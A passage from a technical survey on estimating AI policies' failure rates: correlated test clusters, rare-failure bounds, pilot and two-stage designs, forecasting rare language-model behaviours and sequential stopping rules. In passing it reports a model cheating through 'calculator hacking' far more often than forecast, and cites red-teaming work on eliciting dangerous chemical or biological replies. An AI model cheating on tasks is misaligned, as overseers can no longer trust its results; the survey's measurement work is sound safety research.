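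*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case. The project was building a classifier to read messages in Kinyarwanda, a language spoken in Rwanda, and judge how urgently patients need care. Its test set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated them all from nine sentences by adding different greetings, time expressions and closing lines. Bayizere did not estimate ρ, but if every row built from the same sentence gets the same result, the test set contains at most nine independent results. One sentence also accounts for half of the rows, so the plain failure fraction would be no more accurate than one from about 3.6 independent tests. Giving the nine sentences equal weight would raise that number to nine.

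The true ρ may be lower, because changes to an input that don't affect its meaning can still affect the result. When Bayizere capitalised 200 inputs, the model changed its answer on 31.5% of them. But the test set contained no capitalised rows, and Bayizere argues that rows start to count as separate observations only if the added text brings in real linguistic variation or is part of what the model has to classify.

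### The local bound with clusters

The earlier lower bound came from two failure rates that n tests could not distinguish. The same argument applies to clustered tests, except that the independent units are the clusters.

Suppose, generously, that the evaluator learns the exact failure rate θ of every sampled cluster, as if each one held infinitely many tests. For the alternative instance, make clusters with high failure rates slightly more common by multiplying the probability of each θ by 1 + t(θ − p), for a small positive t. The probabilities still add up to one because θ − p averages zero. This change raises the overall failure rate by d = t Var(θ). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two instances is at most t² Var(θ) per cluster, and it adds up over the J clusters. Setting the total to 1/2, as before, gives

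d² = Var(θ)/(2J).

The rest of the earlier argument still applies, so at one of the two instances any method has a squared error of at least

d²/16 = ρp(1 − p)/(32J).

This is the bound for independent tests with J/ρ in place of n. It holds for any number of tests per cluster. (It requires J to be at least p/(2ρ(1 − p)), so that no probability becomes negative.)

With finitely many tests per cluster, a second alternative slightly raises the failure rate inside every cluster, and the same steps give a bound of (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(32Jm). Without the 32 in their denominators, the two bounds sum to the variance of the plain failure fraction. So the failure fraction is again within a constant factor of the best possible error, and the difficulty of an instance now depends on both p and ρ.

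When failures are rare, the 1/n term also changes. Suppose one cluster in every J always fails and the others never do. The failure rate is 1/J, but a sample of J clusters contains no failing cluster about 37% of the time. An evaluator who can't rule out this case must replace 1/n with 1/J. If the evaluator knows that ρ is small, the failing clusters can't fail every time, and the term shrinks to roughly one over the effective sample size. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can safely use only the number of clusters as the sample size.

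### No failures on 100 templates

Suppose a policy passes 50 variants of each of 100 templates, or 5,000 tests in total. If the tests are independent, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.06% on its failure rate. If ρ = 1, the 50 variants of each template count as one test, so the policy has passed only 100 tests and the limit is 3%.

If ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the effective sample size is 847. With 847 tests, the formula for independent tests gives a limit of 0.35%. Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the chance of seeing no failures. That chance depends on how failure rates are distributed across the templates, and many different distributions have ρ = 0.1.

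| Assumption about the templates | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.06% |
| ρ = 0.1: a tenth of templates give all variants the same result, the rest are independent | 0.07% |
| ρ = 0.1: failure rates follow a beta distribution | 0.17% |
| ρ = 0.1: the worst possible spread | 0.30% |
| ρ = 0.1: approximation from the effective sample size | 0.35% |
| ρ = 1 | 3.0% |

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each cluster's failure rate comes from a beta distribution. In this example its limit is half that of the approximation, but a run without failures provides no evidence for choosing a beta distribution. The worst spread of failure rates for ρ = 0.1 is a population in which about 97% of templates never fail and the other 3% fail a tenth of the time. A sample of 100 templates includes none of the templates that can fail about 5% of the time. An evaluator who knows ρ but not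 the spread therefore cannot claim a limit below 0.30%.

An evaluator who also doesn't know ρ can only claim that the failure rate is at most 3%. This limit is valid for any ρ because the first variants of the 100 templates are independent tests with failure rate p. They all pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, so the chance that all 5,000 tests pass can't be higher. Getting the limit down to 0.06% without assuming anything about ρ would take 5,000 different templates.

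In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly warn that, for conventional software, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can in the worst case produce "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". They derive upper bounds on the failure probability that allow for correlated outcomes and assume as little as possible about the assessor's prior beliefs.

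### Rare failures and the estimate of ρ

Estimating ρ requires comparing how much results vary between clusters with how much they vary within clusters. If no test fails, the results don't vary, so they are consistent with any value of ρ.

Seeing a few failures may not be enough to estimate the failure rate or ρ. Suppose one template in a thousand always fails, and every other template fails 0.1% of the time. The failure rate is about 0.2% and ρ is about 0.5. A sample of 100 templates has a 90% chance of including none that always fail. The evaluator then sees around five failures in 5,000 tests, usually on different templates, and concludes that the failure rate is 0.1% and that ρ is close to zero. Both estimates are much too low because the sample is missing the kind of template that causes most of the correlation. Testing more variants of the sampled templates wouldn't fix this.

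Even for more common failures, estimates of ρ can be unstable. Qiu estimated ρ 20 times, each time from the templates built on 15 randomly chosen questions. For single attempts, 90% of the estimates lay between 0.66 and 0.85. For a score that counts a problem as failed only if all 16 attempts fail, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.61. *Resolution Diagnostics* also notes that estimates from MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are quite uncertain, even with about 12,000 questions.

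### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

Differences between clusters count as sampling error for generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of questions, but not for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the fixed list. NIST's report AI 800-3 treats the two separately for this reason. With n questions and T runs of each, an estimate of the failure rate on the wider population has variance

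ρp(1 − p)/n + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(nT).

Only the second term applies to the failure rate on the fixed list. Suppose each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set is run 64 times, with p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6. The standard error is then 3.0 percentage points for the wider population and 0.31 for the fixed list. Mustahsan and colleagues give the two-part formula, but also a simpler one, √(p(1 − p)/(nT)), that treats all 10,560 runs as independent. The simpler formula gives 0.49 points, which is about a sixth of the correct value for the wider population and about 1.6 times the correct value for the fixed list.

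Some pairs of models that NIST tested may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also found that two tasks with the same average score can have different sources of variance. Models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table problems were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question, but varied more between questions. Repeated runs are therefore less useful for the table problems, and an evaluator interested in the wider population of questions would do better to add questions.

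The distinction changes the limit for the 100 templates by a factor of 50. If those templates are the only ones that matter, and all are equally common in use, the 0.06% limit is valid whatever ρ is. For a given average failure rate, a run without failures is most likely when all templates fail equally often, as the formula for independent tests assumes. The 3% limit applies to templates that the evaluator hasn't seen. Kim and colleagues treated each of the nine maths templates in their importance sampling experiments as its own task distribution. Correlation between variants therefore doesn't affect their estimates, but the estimates don't apply to other templates.

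A grouping can have a high ρ without causing error. Qiu divided MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each evaluation used all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, the scores varied about three times as much as when every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, which was close to what the design effect predicted. But with the fixed mix, ordinary 95% intervals captured the true score 99% of the time, so the correlation had only reflected the changing mix.

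### Tests along one path

The miles of a long test drive don't fall into separate clusters. Neighbouring miles are closely related and distant ones hardly at all. Let rₖ be the correlation between results k steps apart, known as the autocorrelation. In a long path whose conditions don't drift over time, it multiplies the variance of the failure fraction by about

1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …).

If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor φ with each step, this factor equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9 it is 19, so 10,000 miles give about as much information as 526 independent ones. Unlike sampling more from a cluster with a fixed ρ, driving further adds information without limit, as long as the correlation dies away.

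A drive without failures raises the same problem as the 100 templates. Suppose failures come in stretches that last ten miles on average, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.9. The chance of seeing no failures then depends on how often a stretch begins. After 10,000 miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the share of miles with a failure is about 0.3%, compared with 0.03% if miles were independent. Dividing the 10,000 miles by 19 to get an effective sample size would give a limit of 0.57%, nearly twice as high as necessary. Both calculations require knowing how long the stretches last, which the evaluator can't learn from a drive without failures.

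Dependence along a path reduces accuracy less when estimating the value of each state, as in the Markov reward processes described earlier. Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, compared estimates from one long path with estimates from independently sampled steps. If the value model could represent the true values, the two were about equally accurate once the sample was large enough. This held even when the system moved slowly between parts of its state space.

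Temporal-difference methods learn from the error at each step, which is the gap between a state's value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When the values are the true ones, this error averages zero given the current state, whatever came before, so the errors along a path are uncorrelated even though the states are correlated.

If the model can't represent the true values, part of the gap depends on the state. Neighbouring states are similar, so these errors accumulate along the path. In Duan and Wainwright's simulations of this case, a single path gave worse estimates than independent steps, and the difference grew as the system moved more slowly between states. Looking several steps ahead before updating the estimate reduced the extra error. They also proved a minimax lower bound that contains both kinds of error, so the extra error isn't just a weakness of the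 usual methods.

This result doesn't help with the plain failure fraction of a drive. That fraction depends on how much of the drive happened to be in rain or heavy traffic, and those conditions are correlated from mile to mile.

### Intervals with few clusters

The usual remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds up the failures in each cluster first, so it doesn't need an estimate of ρ. If cluster j has mⱼ tests and fⱼ failures, it is

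(1/n) × √(Σ (fⱼ − mⱼp̂)²),

where n is the total number of tests. With few clusters it tends to be too small, because p̂ comes from the same clusters and so lies closer to their results than p does. If nothing fails, it is zero.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tests a correction for small numbers of clusters. The correction divides the number of tests by the estimated design effect, then multiplies the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding cutoff of Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom and J is the number of clusters. With five clusters, the second step halves the effective sample size.

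Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy on texts by different people, with a ρ of about 0.1. The simulation used Agresti–Coull intervals, which add a few imaginary successes and failures to the data. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals that used only the design effect captured the true accuracy 93.0% of the time, and the t correction raised this to 94.7%. The more familiar normal interval still captured the true accuracy too rarely after correction.

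Bootstrap methods estimate the error by resampling the data many times. A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters, and a hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the tests within each one. In the same simulation, with imaginary observations added, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true accuracy 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap's 94.7%. The hierarchical intervals were too wide when each person had only about three texts. For data along a path, a block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive steps. The stretches should be longer than the correlation lasts, and there must be many of them, since each one acts as a cluster.

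A bootstrap cannot measure variation between clusters if the sample doesn't contain that variation. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from varying numbers of repositories and checked how often a nominal 95% interval from the cluster bootstrap contained the true score. It did 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, and 53% with two. With one repository, the interval never contained the true score, because every bootstrap sample was identical to the original and the interval had no width.

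Intervals did much better when ρ came from earlier results. Qiu estimated ρ from other systems' results on the same tasks and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. The widened interval contained the true score about 94% to 95% of the time, even with one repository. The same approach worked for single attempts on maths templates. For the score over 16 attempts, where the estimates of ρ were unstable, the interval contained the true score only 76% of the time when all the problems came from ten templates.

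Hierarchical models describe the clusters and the tests inside them together. NIST's report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, in which each question has its own difficulty. On data from 22 language models, these mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they rely on more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

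Zhang and Martinez tested a hierarchical model on a harder problem, estimating a judge's error rates without any human labels. A model that treated repeated judgments as independent gave 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate that missed the true value in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial version gave intervals about twelve times as wide on the balanced data, and they contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings. On the harder data, its intervals contained the true value in only 12 of 21 settings, mostly because in a third of those settings the judge was no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and ten judgments per item, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 36% of the time.

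The more reliable remedy is to sample more clusters. For a fixed number of tests, the variance given by the two-part formula is smallest when every test comes from a different cluster. But new clusters can take much longer to produce than new tests. Bayizere's program generates about 7,700 rows per second, whereas a person takes an estimated two to three minutes to write a new sentence. If a new cluster takes c times as long as one more test, the variance for a given total time is smallest with about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) tests per cluster. When writing a template takes as long as 100 runs, the best number of variants per template is 30 if ρ = 0.1, but only about 6 if ρ = 0.74.

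## Whether the difficulty can be known before testing

The best number of variants per template depends on ρ, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. Even when tests are independent and ρ doesn't matter, the right number of tests depends on the failure rate, which is also unknown.

### A sample size that depends on the answer

For independent tests, the difficulty depends only on the failure rate p. Measuring p to within 10% takes n = 384(1 − p)/p tests, so p = 384/(n + 384). Anyone who knew exactly how many tests were necessary would therefore already know the failure rate. Wu and Kawai describe the number of samples needed to estimate an average as "infeasible to determine exactly in practice".

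A rough estimate of the failure rate p would be enough for planning. If p is small and the evaluator knows it to within a factor of two, the planned number of tests is also right to within about a factor of two. But no fixed number of tests n guarantees an estimate that accurate, because a policy with a failure rate far below 1/n almost always passes all n tests, whatever its exact rate.

To fix n in advance, the evaluator needs a lower bound on p from a source other than the tests, which is available only if the policy has a known weakness. Suppose an input makes up 1 in 540 of the tasks and the policy fails on it half the time, as Gemini did with 35 × 43 in the fruit harvest problem. Then p is at least 1/1,080, and about 414,000 tests are enough to measure it to within 10%.

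### Pilot samples

An evaluator can run a small pilot and use its failure rate to plan the main evaluation. How well this works depends on the number of failures in the pilot. The table uses exact binomial intervals for a pilot of 1,000 tests.

| Failures in the pilot | 95% interval for p | Tests for ±10% of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.0037 | 104,000 to unlimited |
| 1 | 0.000025 to 0.0056 | 69,000 to 15 million |
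| 4 | 0.0011 to 0.010 | 37,000 to 352,000 |
| 10 | 0.0048 to 0.018 | 21,000 to 80,000 |
| 30 | 0.020 to 0.043 | 9,000 to 19,000 |

If a pilot finds four failures, the planned number of tests is uncertain by a factor of about 9. If it finds only one, the factor is about 220. A larger pilot reduces this uncertainty only if it produces more failures. The factor is the same for four failures in 100,000 tests as for four in 1,000.

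Thirty failures narrow the range to a factor of about two. Collecting them takes far fewer tests than the main evaluation, which will produce about 384 failures for any small p. However, the evaluator can't say in advance how many tests it will take to get 30 failures. Testing until they appear solves this, but that is already a stopping rule rather than a pilot of fixed size.

Pilots work better for an absolute margin, because the number of tests needed can't exceed the worst case. If 10 of 100 pilot tests fail, p is probably between 0.049 and 0.176, and a margin of 0.01 requires between 1,800 and 5,600 tests. Planning for 5,600 still means running about 40% fewer tests than the worst case of 9,604.

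With clustered tests, the pilot also has to estimate ρ. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

### Two-stage designs

If the main evaluation is sized from a pilot's point estimate, it can be too small for the final interval to meet its target. A two-stage design builds the pilot's uncertainty into the guarantee. The statistician Charles Stein published the classic version in 1945, for normally distributed data with unknown variance. His method estimates the variance from the first stage and uses that estimate to set the total sample size. It gives exact coverage because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. This reasoning doesn't apply to coin tosses, because the fraction of failures in the sample determines both its mean and its variance.

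An evaluator can get around this by splitting the permitted 5% chance of a miss between the stages. Suppose 5 of 500 first-stage tests fail. With 99% confidence, p is below about 0.026. The second stage then needs enough tests for a margin of 0.01 at 96% confidence, assuming p = 0.026:

2.05² × 0.026 × 0.974/0.01² ≈ 1,070.

The total is about 1,570 tests, a sixth of the worst-case number. The chance of a miss is at most 5% (1% + 4%), plus any error from the normal approximation.

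The final estimate in this design uses only the second stage, because pooling the stages would bias it. A pilot with unusually few failures leads to a small second stage, so that pilot gets more weight in the pooled average and biases the estimate downward. With a relative target, the bias is upward, because a pilot with too many failures leads to a small second stage.

For relative error, the size of the second stage depends on the lower limit for p, which is zero after a clean pilot. Wu and Kawai's review includes a two-stage method for averages in general, which requires a known upper bound on the kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme results, and is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. For a coin toss it equals

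1/(p(1 − p)) − 3.

Assuming that the kurtosis is at most 1,000 therefore means assuming that p is at least about 0.001. The method still needs a lower bound on p, but the bound is harder to recognise because it is stated in terms of kurtosis.

### Predictions from earlier models and similar tasks

There seem to be few studies from 2025 and 2026 that predict a policy's failure rate, or an evaluation's variance, before any testing. Most related work instead predicts which tasks or runs will fail.

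The most useful data on earlier versions come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Their simplest forecast was that each rate would match the preceding model's. They compared this with a simulation in which the new model wrote the next reply in real conversations between users and an older model, and another model graded the replies. Because the simulation requires running the new model, it amounts to a large pilot.

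The simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the earlier version's rate was in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average. But in the 11 categories where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. An earlier version's rate is a good estimate when little has changed, but the evaluator doesn't know beforehand how much has changed.

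Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and they usually agreed to within a factor of 2 to 5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An evaluator who relied on that forecast would have planned 23 million tests to measure the rate to within 10% of its value, when 1.1 million were enough. If the goal had been a fixed absolute margin instead, the same mistake would have made the sample too small. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

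Outside evaluators can run a similar simulation on public conversations. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes doing this with about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%, so the rule of three limits these forecasts too.

Results from other models can show which tasks are risky. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted a model's failures from those of the most similar model with an AUC of 0.88, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure above a random success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a majority vote of the other models scored 0.74. A related method that pools several similar models did well on recent models with plenty of benchmark data, but scored only 0.51 on Yi-34B. Even a perfect AUC doesn't measure how common failures are, because halving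 every predicted probability leaves the ranking unchanged.

Item-difficulty models predict failure rates. The Rasch model gives each policy an ability and each task a difficulty, and sets the probability of failure at 1/(1 + exp(ability − difficulty)). An evaluator could estimate the difficulties from other models' results and the policy's ability from other benchmarks, then calculate the failure rate p for a new set of tasks without running any of them. When failures are rare, an error of one unit in the estimated ability changes both p and the planned sample size by a factor of about 2.7. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) fits Rasch models to coding agents to check whether apparent strengths on particular issues exceed chance, not to plan sample sizes.

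Other predictors need some test results first. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines what an evaluator can know before a run, such as the wording of a software issue and the model's identity. It compares these with a "difficulty oracle", the task's failure rate in other runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five answers to each prompt and predicts which prompts will fail under deeper sampling. Five answers alone are not enough to find these prompts, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time passes all five attempts 59% of the time.

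Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had already explained why weaker agents' failures are a better guide to where the final agent will fail than to how often. In their simplified model, agent θ fails in situation x with probability g(x)h(θ). Weaker agents from earlier in training fail often enough to reveal g, the pattern of difficult situations. But they don't reveal h for the final agent, so its failure rate is still unknown.

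One method trains a network on failures recorded during the agent's training and uses it to choose situations for importance sampling. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 tests instead of 11,000 in a driving simulator, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for a simulated humanoid. The method relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to earlier versions. If training has removed the old failures and introduced new ones, the network chooses the wrong situations.

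### Forecasts from near misses

A passed test can still show how close the policy came to failing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used this kind of information to estimate the probability that a small language model would rank a particular token as its top choice for the next token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the budget was 65,536 model runs, so random sampling would usually have found nothing.

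One of their methods divides the model's internal activations on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real inputs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The extra information comes from assuming that the two parts are independent. The method beat random sampling, but importance sampling usually did better still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies a form of multilevel splitting to the same problem, with rising levels of a continuous score as the stages.

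Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the idea to whole deployments. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Find the elicitation probability pᵢ of each of m sampled prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ), which rises with pᵢ.
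3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate S(ψ), the fraction of all prompts that score above it.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, using 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. A few large misses must have raised the straight-line average, since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The straight-line forecasts were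 too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The more relevant forecast for choosing a sample size is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. If crossing the threshold counts as a failure, this fraction is p. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the true fraction was below 1/m, so that the sample would often contain no failures. The average error was a factor of about 7 with 100 prompts and about 6 with 1,000. A sample size based on such a forecast would typically be wrong by a similar factor. The forecast is still much more useful than a clean pilot, which sets no upper limit on the sample size needed.

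Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. Angell and colleagues point out that this was a proxy, because estimating the probability of any harmful reply by sampling takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues did so on a smaller scale, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each prompt. Their average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when simply using the highest probability in the sample. But 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts is 100,000 replies, so replacing a pilot with this method would still take a lot of sampling.

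The forecast also depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this, because the maximum of many draws from a wide range of distributions approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, for which log S is nearly straight in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Even with a perfectly straight tail, the usual way of placing the ten points makes the forecast too high on average. This fits with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts tended to be slightly high in a red-teaming experiment.

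A rare kind of prompt causes a worse problem. If it makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts, a sample of 1,000 misses it 99% of the time, and the line then describes only the other prompts. A deployment of a million prompts contains about ten of the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum found large errors on real conversations too. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

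Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail is easy to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Developers can do this, but an outside evaluator has to test the model as it is. ALE's extrapolation from amplified failure rates relies on a similar straight line.

### Easy instances that no interval can confirm

Tests sometimes produce an accurate estimate without giving the evaluator a way to show that it is accurate. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a driving policy's failure rate at exactly 50 km/h from tests at many speeds. If the failure rate changes smoothly with speed, averaging over a wide range of speeds gives an accurate answer. But if it can change abruptly, only tests very close to 50 km/h are relevant, and the estimate is much noisier.

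Statisticians have studied this problem as estimating the height of a curve at one point from noisy data. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Cai, 2012) reviews the results. A single method can achieve close to the smallest possible error on both smooth and rough curves without knowing the smoothness in advance. The penalty for not knowing it is usually a logarithmic factor in the error. For confidence intervals, Mark Low showed in 1997 that the penalty can be so large that adapting to unknown smoothness is essentially impossible, and Cai and Low developed a general theory in 2004.

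The reason is another two-point argument. Let f be a smooth curve, and let g be the same curve with a narrow spike of height d added at the point of interest. Let V be the total variation distance between the data distributions under f and g, which is small when the spike is narrow enough. A valid 95% interval must contain g's height at that point with probability at least 0.95 when g is true. Switching from g to f changes the probability of any event by at most V, so when f is true the interval still contains g's height with probability at least 0.95 − V. It must also contain f's height with probability at least 0.95, so it contains both with probability at least 0.9 − V. An interval that contains both is at least d long, so the average length under f is at least (0.9 − V)d, even though f has no spike.

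An estimate doesn't have to allow for both curves at once. A method that assumes smoothness is accurate if f is true and off by about d if g is true, which is no worse than the unavoidable error for rough curves. It therefore does well in either case, but it doesn't reveal which curve is the true one.

The interval can be much longer than the estimate's typical error. For curves with a bounded second derivative, the typical error shrinks like n^(−2/5). If the evaluator must also allow for much rougher curves, whose height can change by as much as the square root of the distance between two points, the interval's length shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Leaving constants aside, with a million observations the interval on a smooth curve is about eight times as long as it would be if the evaluator knew the curve was smooth. A narrower interval around the adaptive estimate would miss the true height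 too often.

Estimating a single failure rate p avoids this problem because p determines both the answer and how hard it is to estimate. Any rate q that n tests can't distinguish from p has a similar variance, up to the 1/n term from the local bound. An interval based on the observed failures can therefore be short for an easy instance and still be valid for every p. This lets the evaluator show after testing that the instance is easy, even though they can't know it beforehand. For example, after 10 failures in 10,000 independent tests, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, which is about 14 times narrower than the worst-case margin of ±0.0098.

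This no longer holds once a second unknown affects the difficulty. In the earlier example of 5,000 clean tests on 100 templates, the failure fraction is very accurate if the tests are independent, even if the evaluator doesn't know that they are. But an interval valid for every ρ has to extend to 3%, while one that assumed independence could stop at 0.06%.

Restrictions on the shape of the curve can make adaptation possible again. If the failure rate can only rise with speed, a narrow spike at 50 km/h is impossible, because the rate would have to come back down. Cai describes an interval for curves that only fall. Its length is within a constant factor of the best possible at each of a range of smoothness levels. For the lowest point of a convex function, Cai and colleagues obtained intervals that adapt to each individual function. But an evaluator needs a reason to believe such a restriction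 holds, and it is hard to think of one for a language model's prompts.

Forecasts of the worst prompt in a deployment face the same limit. Suppose no prompt to policy A has an elicitation probability above 0.01, and policy B is identical except that it always fails on 1 in 100,000 prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing all of those prompts, in which case the results look the same as for A. A deployment of a million prompts will almost certainly include at least one of them. A valid 95% interval for the highest elicitation probability in deployment must therefore include 1 at least 95% of the time for B, and so at least about 94% of the time for A. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement, and any useful ones would have to assume something about the prompts that the sample missed.

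## Stopping rules that find the sample size during testing

An evaluator who can't work out the right number of tests in advance can use the results to decide when to stop. Anyone who wants a relative margin of error needs such a rule, because no fixed number of tests is enough for every failure rate. The simplest stopping rule is based on the number of failures seen so far.

### Counting failures instead of tests

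In inverse binomial sampling, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane described in 1945, the evaluator chooses a number of failures k and keeps testing until the kth failure. The wait for each failure has mean 1/p and variance (1 − p)/p², so the total number of tests N has mean k/p and standard deviation √(k(1 − p))/p. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √((1 − p)/k), which is about 1/√k when failures are rare. The estimate k/N has roughly the same relative error.

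So 100 failures give a standard error of about 10% of p, whether p is 0.1 or 0.00001. The evaluator doesn't need to know p in advance, because testing goes on longer when failures are rarer. On average, it takes 1,000 tests when p is 0.1 and 10 million when p is 0.00001.

The estimate k/N is slightly too high on average (by about 1% of p when k = 100) because testing always ends on a failure. Leaving out the last test gives (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is unbiased.

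For a 95% margin of 10%, the normal approximation gives k = 1.96²/0.1², or about 384 failures. When p is small, reaching 384 failures takes about as many tests as an evaluator would plan if they already knew p. But the approximation doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular k, so several researchers have looked for rules that do.

### Guarantees that hold for every failure rate

In 2000, Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross published a rule for any independent scores between 0 and 1, including a score of 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For a relative error of ε and a permitted chance δ of a miss, it uses the threshold

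Υ₁ = 1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε².

The algorithm is:

1. Start with N = 0 tests and a total score of S = 0.
2. Run a test, add 1 to N and add the test's score to S.
3. If S is still below Υ₁, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop and report Υ₁/N.

For a 10% error at 95% confidence, Υ₁ is 1,166.8, so testing stops at the 1,167th failure. This is three times as many failures as the normal approximation requires.

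*Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (Chen, 2007) pointed out a gap in the original proof. The estimate is too high if testing stops too early and too low if it stops too late. Dagum and colleagues proved that stopping too early is unlikely and wrote that the proof for stopping too late was similar. Testing runs too long if S is still below Υ₁ after K tests, where K is Υ₁/((1 − ε)p) rounded down. But their inequality gives the required bound only if the number of tests is at least the unrounded value, which usually means K + 1 or more. S may have reached Υ₁ by then, so the bound can miss cases where testing ran too long.

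Chen closed the gap with a different argument. It shows that any threshold above

(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/((1 + ε) ln(1 + ε) − ε)

is enough, which is 839 failures in the example. Since 1,167 is larger, the original rule is valid too, but it wastes tests. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision*, gave a separate proof for the same kind of rule with a threshold of about 751. Chen's sharper calculation for pass-or-fail tests gives the same number.

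*An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) reduced the number to 385 by adding randomness. In this Gamma Bernoulli scheme, the evaluator draws a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1 after every test and adds it to a running total R. The evaluator stops testing at the kth failure and estimates the failure rate as (k − 1)/R.

The total that builds up between one failure and the next has an exponential distribution with mean 1/p, so multiplying R by p gives a gamma distribution that depends on k but not on p. The relative error therefore has the same distribution for every policy, and one calculation finds the smallest k that works for all of them. Huber's text gives k = 388 for this example, but the paper's table implies 385, which is the correct minimum. With 38,500 tests, the added randomness contributes an error of only about 0.5% of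 p.

| Rule, for ±10% of p at 95% confidence | Failures needed | Average tests at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dagum and colleagues | 1,167 | 117,000 |
| Chen's formula | 839 | 84,000 |
| Gajek and colleagues | 751 | 75,000 |
| Huber | 385 | 38,500 |
| Fixed sample, if p were known | – | 37,600 |

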